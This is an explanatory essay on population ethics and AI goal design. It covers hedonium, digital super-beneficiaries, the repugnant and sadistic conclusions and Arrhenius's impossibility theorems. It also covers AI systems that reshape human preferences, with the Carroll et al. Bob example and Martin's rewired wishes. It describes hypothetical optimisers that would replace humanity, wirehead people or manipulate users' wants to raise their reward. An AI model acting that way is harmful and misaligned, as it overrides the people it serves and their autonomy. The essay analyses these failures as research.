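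The calculation assumes that the minds feel something. An agent that thought this had a 5% chance of being true would expect 5,000 units of welfare from the minds, so it would choose the modest human lives. At 7%, it would choose the minds.

### Small minds and giant minds

A designer of minds wouldn't be limited to three sizes. Suppose that a being's welfare depends on its cost c according to the formula w = k × cᵃ, where k and a are constants. Then

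Total = R × k × cᵃ⁻¹

If a is less than 1, doubling a being's resources less than doubles its welfare, so the agent gets the highest total from the smallest minds that can feel. If a is greater than 1, doubling the resources more than doubles the welfare, so the agent should put everything into one giant mind. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss both possibilities and point out that human-sized minds would be best only if the curve relating welfare to resources had a kink or threshold near our size. That would be a suspicious coincidence, unless well-being is defined in terms of human experience.

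Parfit's repugnant conclusion is relevant to the case of small minds. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) reprints his claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". Philosophers often picture such a life as one of Muzak and potatoes, with no great suffering and very little to enjoy.

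Parfit's comparison sets no limit on resources, and adding one changes the result for human beings. Suppose each person needs 1 unit of resources to bring their life up to zero welfare. With 2 units their welfare is 20, with 3 it is 36, and with 4 it is 44. Welfare per unit is then 0, 10, 12 and 11, so an agent maximising total welfare with 1,000 units should create 333 people with 3 units each. People with barely more than 1 unit each would produce almost no welfare, because nearly all the resources would go on keeping them alive. Such an agent therefore has a reason to make human beings fairly well off, but that reason disappears for minds that need almost no resources to keep running.

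Nozick's "utility monster" is a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so the total rule seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. In ordinary life, people usually get less from each extra unit of resources, which is why Musk would hardly miss a billion dollars. The monster's gains don't diminish in this way. If welfare is the square of resources (a = 2 and k = 1), a hundred beings with 10 units each have a total welfare of 10,000, while one being with all 1,000 units has a welfare of a million.

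Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best-off human's. But he noted that we can get as much wellbeing by imagining millions of lives instead, and the number of lives has no obvious limit. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds could be utility monsters in either way, through the quality of their lives or through their numbers. They call such minds "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" is disrespectful to a being that may be unusual only in how well its life goes.

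### What hedonium leaves out

To make hedonium, the agent redesigns minds to contain only what pleasure requires, so that each unit of pleasure takes fewer resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might do this. It would turn matter into *computronium*, which is arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and use it to run minds in a state of euphoria. It could leave out memory, language and sensory perception, and simulate the rest of each mind only roughly. It could also look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of their machinery.

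Unlike the people in Parfit's repugnant conclusion, each mind in hedonium may be ecstatic. Someone who rejects Parfit's huge population because its members have such poor lives can't reject hedonium for the same reason. They would have to say that its minds lack something other than pleasure, as critics of the bliss loop do.

The AI would also be relying on its definition of pleasure every time it removed something from a mind. If pleasure is always something added to a sensation, as research on hedonic hotspots suggests, a mind without sensations might have nothing to enjoy, and the AI could fill the universe with circuits that feel nothing.

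### Cheaper and happier than humans

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might get more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Some apply only if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but most of the others would matter to a hedonist.

Copying affects the number of deaths as well as births. Someone who deletes a digital mind can replace it at once with a fully formed copy of the latest edition, whereas human parents have to wait nine months for a baby. Economic pressure could therefore lead to very large numbers of short lives, with owners constantly erasing outdated minds to free the hardware for better ones. Under the total rule, every such replacement would be an improvement if the new mind gained more than the old one lost.

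Digital minds also wouldn't need houses or suffer from bad weather. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom use these figures only as an illustration, but they expect the difference in costs to be large because hardware has become enormously cheaper and human bodies haven't.

Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human nerve cells fire, so a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. But running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, at least at first, so speed alone may not increase welfare per unit of resources. Speed still makes a digital mind a plausible utility monster, because it lets one individual keep benefiting from more resources long after a human would have run out of uses for them.

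A mind running a thousand times as fast may not get a thousand times as much out of a pleasant minute. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen asks how subjective time bears on welfare, since a minute can feel much longer or shorter than it is, and digital minds might experience time very differently from us.

Finally, a designer could make pleasures stronger and more frequent. Evolution made our pleasures depend on hunger, libido and novelty because those limits helped our ancestors reproduce. It may also have made pain more intense than pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, but no single meal matters that much, since starvation takes weeks. If so, the reasons our best moments are much weaker than our worst wouldn't apply to a designed mind. Humans could have such improvements too, but rebuilding a living brain is likely to be harder than designing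 a new mind, and might destroy things we value in ourselves.

### Does an exact copy add anything?

The easiest way to make a billion happy minds is to design one and copy it. Whether this produces a billion times as much happiness depends on whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or only one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the belief in two experiences "Duplication" and the belief in one "Unification", and argues for Duplication.

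His main argument is that Unification has implications about pain that are very hard to believe. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in agony adds no pain, so a hedonist would see nothing wrong with making the copy. Torturing a man would likewise add no pain if a brain in exactly the same state already existed in another galaxy.

He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist. This counts against Unification, but an infinite universe is also a problem for the total rule under Duplication. If the universe already contains infinite pleasure and pain, nothing we do changes the totals.

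The only defender of Unification that Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who holds that all conscious life belongs to a single person. Most of us don't believe that, and the argument from torture seems strong enough to reject Unification for pain. The question of value is less clear, because someone could agree that a second identical life of bliss contains a second experience and still think it adds less value than the first, much as critics of sameness think the thousandth identical hour adds less.

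Bostrom imagines a conscious computer built of copper wires. Someone splits every wire and component lengthwise and insulates the halves from each other, making two thinner computers that run the same program independently. According to Duplication, there are now two streams of experience, though there is no more copper and no mind is any happier. An agent maximising pleasure would therefore have a reason to slice its computers as thinly as it could while keeping them working.

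Bostrom argues that parts of a computer must be able to operate independently before they can support separate experiences. If he is right, the shared machinery in his account of hedonium might defeat its purpose. An AI that made a thousand minds share most of their parts could end up counting one experience a thousand times.

Unification would do little to stop the mass production of minds, because the agent could make each copy slightly different. Varying just 33 small yes-or-no traits is enough to make more than eight billion distinct minds.

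### Averages

Since the total rule can favour vast numbers of lives with low welfare, an obvious alternative is to maximise average welfare. Averaging would still give Hibbard's machine an incentive to change the number of people, though he hoped it wouldn't.

Suppose five people score 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2 for happiness, an average of 6. Removing the person at 2 raises the average to 7, and then removing the person at 4 raises it to 8. The person at 7 is now below average, and removing her raises it to 8.5. The average is highest, at 9, when only the happiest person is left.

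Hibbard would prevent this by giving the dead the lowest possible score. Philosophers usually prevent it by averaging over the whole lives of everyone who ever lives. Killing someone then leaves her in the average and normally lowers her lifetime score. Either change prevents most of the killing, but maximising the average still means not creating anyone whose life would be below average. If the average is 7, a child with a life worth 6 counts as making the world worse, even if she would be glad of her life and harm nobody. Parfit pointed out that whether we ought to have children would then depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

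The average rule can even favour creating people who suffer. Suppose a hundred people have welfare of 10, and an agent must add either a hundred people at 1 or one person at −1, where a negative score means a life not worth living. Adding the hundred lowers the average to 5.5, while adding the one who suffers lowers it only to about 9.9, so the rule favours adding the one who suffers. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls results of this kind the "sadistic conclusion".

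### Minimising suffering

Some people think the mistake is to count happiness at all, and that we should only try to reduce suffering, a view called negative utilitarianism. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that, under this view, a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. He called such a ruler a benevolent world-exploder. The objection is usually credited to Smart, although the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar one in 1955. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, if told to minimise suffering, would be in the same position as Smart's ruler but have more power.

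Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarians face an objection at least as serious. He imagines someone who can kill everyone on Earth and replace us with genetically altered animals, brains in vats or conscious machines, whose total welfare would be slightly greater than ours. Under the total rule, this is right if no better option is available, even if Earth is already a paradise where nobody suffers.

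Suppose the present world will contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and that replacing everyone would result in 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 300 | 100 | 200 |

A negative utilitarian would kill everyone, and an ordinary utilitarian would kill everyone and replace them. If anyone killed had to be replaced, only the ordinary utilitarian would still want to kill people.

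Utilitarians can say that killing everyone would hardly ever have the best results in practice. Knutsson thinks this defence works about equally well for negative and ordinary utilitarianism. Killing only human beings would leave wild animals to suffer, possibly in greater numbers, and suffering creatures might evolve again even if all the animals died. A negative utilitarian would also have to worry that an AI used to kill humanity might then create far more minds than it destroyed. For an ordinary utilitarian, the risk is that the beings meant to replace humanity might never be built, or might be miserable.

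The other usual defence is that a good utilitarian would develop habits and principles that made mass murder unthinkable. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right according to the theory, and that someone deciding the fate of every living thing has more reason than anyone to stop and calculate.

Knutsson goes further and claims that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to produce happiness, since we already accept putting down an injured animal. That seems persuasive for a world full of torment, but much less so for a paradise where people get an occasional headache. A negative utilitarian would destroy that paradise too if nothing else prevented the headaches. Knutsson doesn't believe that any experience is better than neutral. Few readers will agree, but his comparison of the two theories doesn't depend on it. A total utilitarian who rejects negative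 utilitarianism because of the ruler's weapon still has to explain why replacement is any better.

Some would say that replacing humans with happier beings is better, at least if nobody is killed to bring it about. Knutsson quotes Tännsjö, who hopes that happier beings will one day take our place and imagines a sky where every twinkling light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may mean that they would replace us gradually and peacefully. But a rule that strictly maximises total welfare would favour this over killing people only if it produced at least as much welfare, and waiting for eight billion people to die of old age uses resources that could support happier beings.

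### Raising the bar for a worthwhile life

One way to repair the total rule is to subtract a critical level, set above zero, from everyone's welfare before adding. If the critical level is 2, the rich human lives that 1,000 units can support now score 100 × (50 − 2) = 4,800. The modest ones score 4,000, and the stripped-down minds come last at −100,000.

But the agent will now look for the highest (w − 2)/c. If it can make a mind with welfare of 3 from 0.02 units, it can make 50,000 of them, for a total score of 50,000. A critical level rules out huge numbers of dull lives, but not hedonium made of minds with welfare above that level.

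It also brings back the sadistic conclusion. With the level at 2, creating 100,000 people with lives slightly worth living, at 1, scores −100,000, while creating 1,000 people in torment at −50 scores only −52,000. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thinks the name is unfair to people who hold this view, since they would regret that the tormented people existed. But he can't see how the view could be true.

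Another repair gives each extra life less value as the population grows. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the textbook that Chappell co-wrote, explains that such rules behave like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many. They therefore tend to have the average view's problems when an agent can mass-produce minds.

### Counting only those who exist anyway

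Many people's first reaction to the island is that the newcomers shouldn't have counted, since nobody would have missed out if the agent had never made them. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this idea in a 1973 slogan, saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If only the original islanders count, replacing them loses 6,000 units of welfare and gains nothing. Implants would still score highest, so this change protects people from replacement but not from the bliss loop.

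Shulman and Bostrom discuss several difficulties with this view. Our decisions about energy and transport affect who meets whom, and so which people will be born. A strict version of the view would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because different people will exist if we do. It would also give us no reason to avoid creating someone whose life would be nothing but agony. Some philosophers make an exception for bad lives, and others give extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else.

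Another weakness is that the view protects us only until a super-beneficiary exists. Before then, we have no duty to make one, and we even have a duty not to if it would harm us. Once one exists, it is as much an existing individual as we are. A simple utilitarian calculation then gives it everything and leaves humanity to die out once we are no longer useful to it.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

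Some philosophers think the total rule needs no revision. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives four arguments for Parfit's conclusion and says that its opponents rely only on an unreliable intuition.

An argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* reaches the conclusion in small steps without assuming the total rule. It starts with 1,000 people at happiness level 10 and adds another 1,000 at level 4, whose lives are worth living and who don't affect the others. It is hard to see how this could make things worse. The next step brings everyone to 7.5. This seems like an improvement, because the total rises from 14,000 to 15,000, the average rises too, and the inequality disappears. If both steps are right, 2,000 people at 7.5 must be better than 1,000 at 10. Repeating the steps eventually leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose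 lives are barely worth living is better than the original 1,000 people. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Zuber and 28 co-authors, who include both defenders and critics of the total view, agree only that the fact that a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to show that the theory is inadequate, and that the field has concentrated on this conclusion too much. They don't ask anyone to accept it. Their reasons differ. Some distrust our reaction to the conclusion because we can't picture very large numbers and are bad at adding up many small benefits. We may also imagine ourselves as members of the populations, or wrongly take a life barely worth living to be a bad one.

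Those doubts are reasonable, but they would apply equally to enthusiasm for a universe of hedonium. The statement also argues that the enormous population may never be a real option, so a theory could imply the repugnant conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice. That is reassuring if the population would be human, since humans take many resources to support, but much less so if an agent can make minds with a thousandth of those resources.

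Average views don't avoid the problem completely either, as Zuber and colleagues note. Suppose 1,000 people have already lived in torment at −100, and we can add either ten people at 100 or a million people at 1. The average would be about −98 with the ten and about 0.9 with the million, so the average rule also ranks a million lives barely worth living above ten wonderful ones.

### What Arrhenius proved

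A theorem explains why one repair after another fails. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three conclusions that most people find unacceptable.

The conditions are modest. One is that if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better. Another is that if adding some people who are worse off than the existing ones is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad. The last is roughly that creating enough people with excellent lives, plus one person with a slightly bad life, is at least as good as creating the same total number of people with lives barely worth living.

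The unacceptable conclusions are the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, and an anti-egalitarian conclusion. The last is that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal population of the same size with less total welfare.

A total utilitarian might answer that he already accepts the repugnant conclusion, so the theorem doesn't trouble him. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) therefore proves a further theorem that doesn't require a theory to avoid that conclusion. Instead, it roughly requires a theory to avoid the *very* repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living make up for any number of terrible ones. The total rule fails this test too, because it ranks 1,000 people at welfare 10 (a total of 10,000) below a population of 1,000 people in torment at −10 and 21,000 people at 1 (a total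 of 11,000).

These theorems prove that certain principles can't all be true together. They don't show which of them is false, and Zuber and colleagues deny that such results are a reason to doubt that ethics makes sense. Adding other values, such as rights or beauty, doesn't remove the conflict, because we can compare populations that differ only in welfare. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, mentions ways to avoid the conflict by changing assumptions about welfare, for example by holding that no number of barely worthwhile lives adds up to a few excellent ones. But an agent that believed this would sacrifice any number of modest lives to create one more excellent life, and someone would have to define for it how good a life must be to count as excellent.

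People manage with inconsistent principles because ordinary decisions rarely bring those principles into conflict. A couple deciding whether to have a third child don't have to compare that with creating a billion minds. But anyone who gives an optimiser a complete ranking of possible populations has to choose which principle to give up.

### Reserving a share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise between humans and super-beneficiaries, such as giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because 0.01% of the wealth such a future could produce would still be vastly more than we have now.

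Bostrom made a similar proposal in *Superintelligence*. An AI could turn the accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way to humans and their descendants. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) objects that what happens in the other galaxies is irrelevant to the choice about this one. If we keep the Milky Way for ourselves, 10²⁴ beings might thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström compares calling this a small sacrifice to excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. But he says that he too would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and their descendants.

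Häggström is right if the total rule is correct and the agent is certain of it. A strict maximiser that already controls everything has no reason to give up even a small percentage. The case for splitting depends on uncertainty about ethics or power. Suppose humans and super-beneficiaries each have an even chance of winning a struggle for everything. Each side can expect about half of what it wants by fighting, but over 90% by agreeing to the split. A participant in the forum discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought* appeals to moral uncertainty instead, calling it "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" not to leave existing beings one galaxy out of billions. The reply's example is a totalitarian leader on Earth with the technology to kill and replace people, where sparing the existing population would not look like such a small sacrifice.

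The harder problem is keeping the agreement once one side could break it. Non-utilitarians would face this problem too. Shulman and Bostrom show that some widely held principles would be enough to ruin us. If the state divides a basic income of 1,000 units equally among 100 humans, each gets 10. If 9,900 digital minds then claim an equal share, everyone gets 0.1, which might be plenty for a digital mind but would starve a human. With equal votes, the digital minds could also outvote us on taxes and property.

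Shulman and Bostrom propose limiting reproduction, and they argue that this needn't be unfair to digital minds. If humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would soon make parents prove that they could support their children. If people could copy themselves before an election, we would probably make them share one vote with their copies.

They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want humans to keep their share. Many people would object if parents engineered a child's wishes like this, but a programmer has to give a new mind some wishes, and might be able to do so without causing the inner conflict we would fear in a child. Such minds could sincerely support the arrangement, but their support would be poor evidence that it was fair to them, because the people who benefited from it had chosen the minds' wishes.

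## Would it be safer to give people what they want?

Most people don't want electrodes in their pleasure centres, so an AI that gave people what they wanted would presumably leave their brains alone. This suggests replacing hedonism with the preference-satisfaction view, according to which a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what she wants. If she wants to raise children and see Venice, doing those things makes her better off, even if they bring her little pleasure. Many economists rely on something like this view, partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings.

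A guest essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that the view suits machines particularly well. Critics of a moral principle proposed for a powerful machine usually object that strict obedience to it would lead to some outcome that nobody wants. A machine that satisfies preferences won't bring about such an outcome. Its programmers also don't need a complete list of what people value, because people's own wants provide one. Minorities are less protected, since everyone else may want an outcome that one person dreads.

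The view also explains what is wrong with Nozick's experience machine, if a want counts as satisfied only when what the person wanted really happens. Someone in the machine who wanted to write a great novel hasn't written one. Muehlhauser and Helm use "desire satisfaction" in this sense, and distinguish it from believing that you have what you wanted.

All of this takes people's wants as given. An AI that could alter brains could also change those wants to fit people's lives.

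### Ten wishes

Suppose a man called Martin has ten equally strong wishes, and six of them have come true. An AI could work on the other four, such as curing his mother's arthritis and getting his novel published. Or it could alter his brain so that his only wish is to lie still, and then let him lie still. He would then have everything he wants, though the plan would have horrified him beforehand.

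Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how the AI scores outcomes. It could also keep Martin's ten wishes and add a thousand more that are already fulfilled, such as the wish that there be at least one star, at least two stars, and so on.

| Way of scoring | Leave Martin alone | One wish, to lie still | Add a thousand trivial wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wishes fulfilled | 60% | 100% | 99.6% |
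| Number fulfilled | 6 | 1 | 1,006 |
| Fulfilled minus unfulfilled | 2 | 1 | 1,002 |
| Unfulfilled wishes, as losses | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Under every method, at least one of the two alterations scores higher than leaving Martin alone. Granting his four remaining wishes would score 100%, 10, 10 and 0 under the respective methods. These scores are never higher than those of the better alteration, and granting the wishes may cost far more.

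Giving strong wishes more weight than weak ones doesn't help, as Parfit showed in 1984 with an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug gives you no pleasure, and the desire isn't painful as long as you satisfy it soon, which you always can because you have a lifetime's supply. After forty years you have satisfied more than 14,000 very strong desires, but hardly anyone would envy you. Parfit suggested looking instead at people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most of us would prefer a life without the addiction. This deals with the drug, but an AI that can make Martin want to lie still can also make him prefer a whole life spent lying still.

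### Rewriting instead of serving

Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a very powerful machine told to satisfy human desires would rewire people to be fully satisfied while lying quietly on the ground. They give two reasons for thinking this would probably score higher than building a utopia for people as they are.

One reason is that people's preferences are inconsistent. A woman looking for a flat might prefer the big one to the cheap one, the cheap one to the one near work, and the one near work to the big one. Whichever she gets, there is another she would rather have. The other reason is that people's preferences conflict. If two candidates want to win the same election, one must lose. An AI could remove such conflicts by making everyone want something they can all have at once.

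For both reasons, nobody could satisfy everyone's present wants completely, whatever resources they had. The reasons don't show that rewriting wants would take few resources, because that depends on how hard it is to alter a brain precisely, which nobody can do at present. But an optimiser designed to get the highest possible score would have a reason to develop the technique even if doing so took a lot of resources. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Muehlhauser and Helm quote, warned against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

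People might not even notice a small alteration. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which volunteers looked at two photographs of faces for a few seconds and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Very few noticed. Some praised the smile of the woman they had just rejected, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn. Little was at stake, and people would certainly notice a swap as important as a change of spouse. Still, an AI trying to learn what people want would find that some of their wants are much less settled than they think.

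### Minds that want fourteen stars

If rewriting human beings is difficult, an AI could create new minds that are easy to satisfy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom describe minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. The first kind of mind has everything it wants from the moment it starts running. If a billion minds want the same button pressed, one press satisfies them all.

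A hedonist has no reason to mass-produce minds unless they can feel, but on many theories a mind can want things without feeling anything. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss an experiment in which a language model controlled characters in a simulated town called Smallville. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked them what they would like to do there. A popular theory holds that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that theory, the character wanted a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that most theories of desire don't require consciousness. The theory that wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it is probably an exception.

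The theory could exclude wishes that seem too silly to count towards anyone's welfare, such as the wish for fourteen stars. Philosophers have long had similar doubts about a man whose great ambition is to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. But excluding such wishes means deciding which wishes are reasonable, and the theory had seemed attractive because people's wants would provide the list of what matters.

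Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that such tests would exclude easily satisfied minds. If a want counts only when the mind is glad to have it, a designer can make the mind glad to have it. If a want counts only when it resembles ordinary human wants, such as those for love, knowledge and achievement, the designer can also give the mind those wants and satisfy them in virtual reality. But such minds would have friends and learn things, so there is much less to object to.

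Comparing how strongly different minds want things requires a common unit, just as comparing their happiness does. A mind's choices can't provide one, because they show only how strongly it wants one thing compared with another. If a designer made all its preferences a thousand times stronger, it would still make the same choices. An AI could give every mind an equal say, but then a digital thermostat, if it has preferences at all, might count as much as a person.

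Some philosophers deny that creating a want and then satisfying it does any good. Peter Singer once compared a want to a debt, which satisfying the want merely pays off. On this view, nobody has a reason to manufacture minds that want fourteen stars. But this is the last scoring method in Martin's table, under which a man who wants only to lie still is as well off as anyone can be.

### Sour grapes

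Even without technology, people's wants often change to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On the preference-satisfaction view, if the fox has really stopped wanting the grapes, he loses nothing by going without them. Elster called such preferences "adaptive". He distinguished them from preferences that people change deliberately, as when a Stoic trains himself to stop caring about wealth, because the fox's preferences change without his choosing or noticing it.

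The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have been poor all their lives may learn to want very little, since wanting more would only make them miserable. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but under 3% of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were probably worse off, if anything. The survey measured how people rated their health, not what they wanted, but someone who doesn't think she is ill is unlikely to ask for a doctor.

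Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, describes an Indian woman called Jayamma who carried bricks on her head at a kiln for decades. Only the men there could move on to better-paid work, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. An employer who wanted to satisfy as many of his workers' preferences as possible would have had no reason to promote her. If she had started to complain, he might have found it cheaper to persuade her to be content than to promote her.

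We shouldn't distrust every preference that has adapted to circumstances. A man who loses the use of his legs and takes up chess instead of climbing has adapted well. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences. In Jayamma's case, the problem seems to be the unfairness she adapted to. To recognise that unfairness, we need some idea of how people should treat her that doesn't come from her own wants.

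An AI system may shape people's wants and then get credit for satisfying them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so what people choose is no longer independent evidence of how well they are doing.

### Before or after the change?

When something changes what a person wants, we need to decide which of their preferences to judge the change by. We could use the ones they had before, the ones they have afterwards, both sets together, or the ones they would have had if they had been better informed. Martin's operation is one test case. Another is Sam, who at eight would much rather play football than learn to read. His teachers make him learn anyway, and at eighteen he loves novels and is glad they did.

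If we go by people's earlier preferences, Martin is safe, since he didn't want the operation. But Sam's education was then a mistake, because he didn't want that either. An AI using this standard would also keep trying to satisfy wants that people have outgrown, such as a childhood wish to become a train driver.

If we judge by the preferences people have afterwards, Sam's education was a success, but so was Martin's operation. Martin may well be more grateful than Sam, since Sam probably has some complaints about his school.

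Requiring a change to satisfy both sets of preferences rules out the operation, but it also rules out teaching Sam to read. It does allow changes that people choose for themselves. Someone who takes an opera course because she would like to enjoy opera may approve of the change both before and after it. Muehlhauser and Helm give a similar example of a woman, Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. An AI that removed her craving would be changing her desires as she wished.

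Asking what people would want if they were better informed gives the most plausible answers. If Sam at eight had known what novels were like, he might have put up with the lessons. But this standard doesn't clearly protect Martin. Being fully informed might include knowing what it feels like to have no unsatisfied wish, and Martin might find that very appealing. He also might be unable to know this without the altered brain, in which case we would be asking the later Martin again.

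We probably distinguish Sam from Martin because Sam's education leaves him able to do more things, including deciding that novels are a waste of time and going back to football, whereas Martin will never reconsider. Giving Martin a further wish, to be able to reconsider, wouldn't help, because the AI could delete that wish along with the others. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on when satisfying preferences in a market still makes people better off, makes the general point that autonomy is both something people want and one of the conditions under which they form their wants.

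### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem mathematically. Researchers usually describe an AI's task with a reward function, which scores each thing that happens, and assume that the function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes his preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the AI's actions change that state. The same action can then get one score from the person as he is and another from the person he becomes.

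In their main example, an AI decides what to show a man called Bob. At first he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores 100. Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob would give at the time, and doing nothing scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories for n steps gives

Total = −100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

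Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist beats doing nothing from the third step onwards, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will do it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the AI can permanently switch a person from one to the other. Suppose the AI could get a higher average score under the new preferences than it ever could by leaving the old ones in place. If it maximises the sum of scores, each based on the person's preferences at the time, it will make the switch as long as it plans far enough ahead. If switching loses C points but then gains g points a step, the gains make up for the loss after C/g steps and exceed it from then on.

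Limiting how far ahead the AI plans isn't a reliable solution. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

They compare eight possible goals for the AI, which include versions of the four answers for Martin and Sam.

| Whose preferences the AI satisfies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It changes him if the new preferences are easier to satisfy |
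| Those he ends up with | It can change him immediately, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Those he started with | It stops him from changing his mind, or makes him miserable |
| Those he would have developed without the AI | It won't help him to improve on them, and may still influence him badly |
| His at each moment, without affecting how they develop | There may be almost nothing it can do |
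| His at the next moment only | It chooses clickbait, and can't carry out useful long-term plans |
| A single set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and satisfying it may still change him |
| Every set he could come to have, compared with doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Satisfying someone's original preferences can mean changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores it at −10 for every step. An AI that acted on his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he no longer wants to be.

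The goal in the last row of the table is their own proposal. The AI may act only if the results would be at least as good as those of doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it chooses one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without being made worse by another. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

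The trouble would get worse as the AI became more powerful, because the rule requires an action to be acceptable under any preferences the AI could give the person. A video recommender can change Bob's preferences only to a limited extent, but an AI that could rewrite his brain could give him almost any preferences, including a hatred of whatever it was about to do. So if we apply the rule strictly, an AI that could make Bob want anything would never be allowed to do anything for him.

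These deliberately simple examples prove that each goal can fail, but not that it often would. Carroll and colleagues also show that we can't judge from the numbers alone whether a change is bad, because a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Sam's reading lessons, for example, could have the same scores as Bob's conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues still hope that AI can help people in acceptable ways, because people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

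### Guiding change instead of preventing it

Research on changing preferences has had limited effect on how developers train AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that the usual methods for adjusting language models to people's preferences still treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that learn what each user wants, but warns that they could gradually lead users to want what is commercially or politically useful. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system's goals would look like the user's own.

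Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree with Carroll and colleagues that an AI's goal has to account for how the AI changes people. But they think that requiring approval from every possible set of preferences would often lead to inaction. They also think it is a mistake to try to avoid influence, because anything people use regularly will affect what they want. They would let an AI try to improve people's well-being, within limits on how it changes them.

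One of these limits is on conflict between what they call layers of preference, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A man who works longer and longer hours to support his family, and so never sees them, has a practical goal that conflicts with what he values. The AI would measure conflicts like this at each step, add them up over time and keep the total below a set level. Another limit is that the person mustn't be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by the preferences he has at the end.

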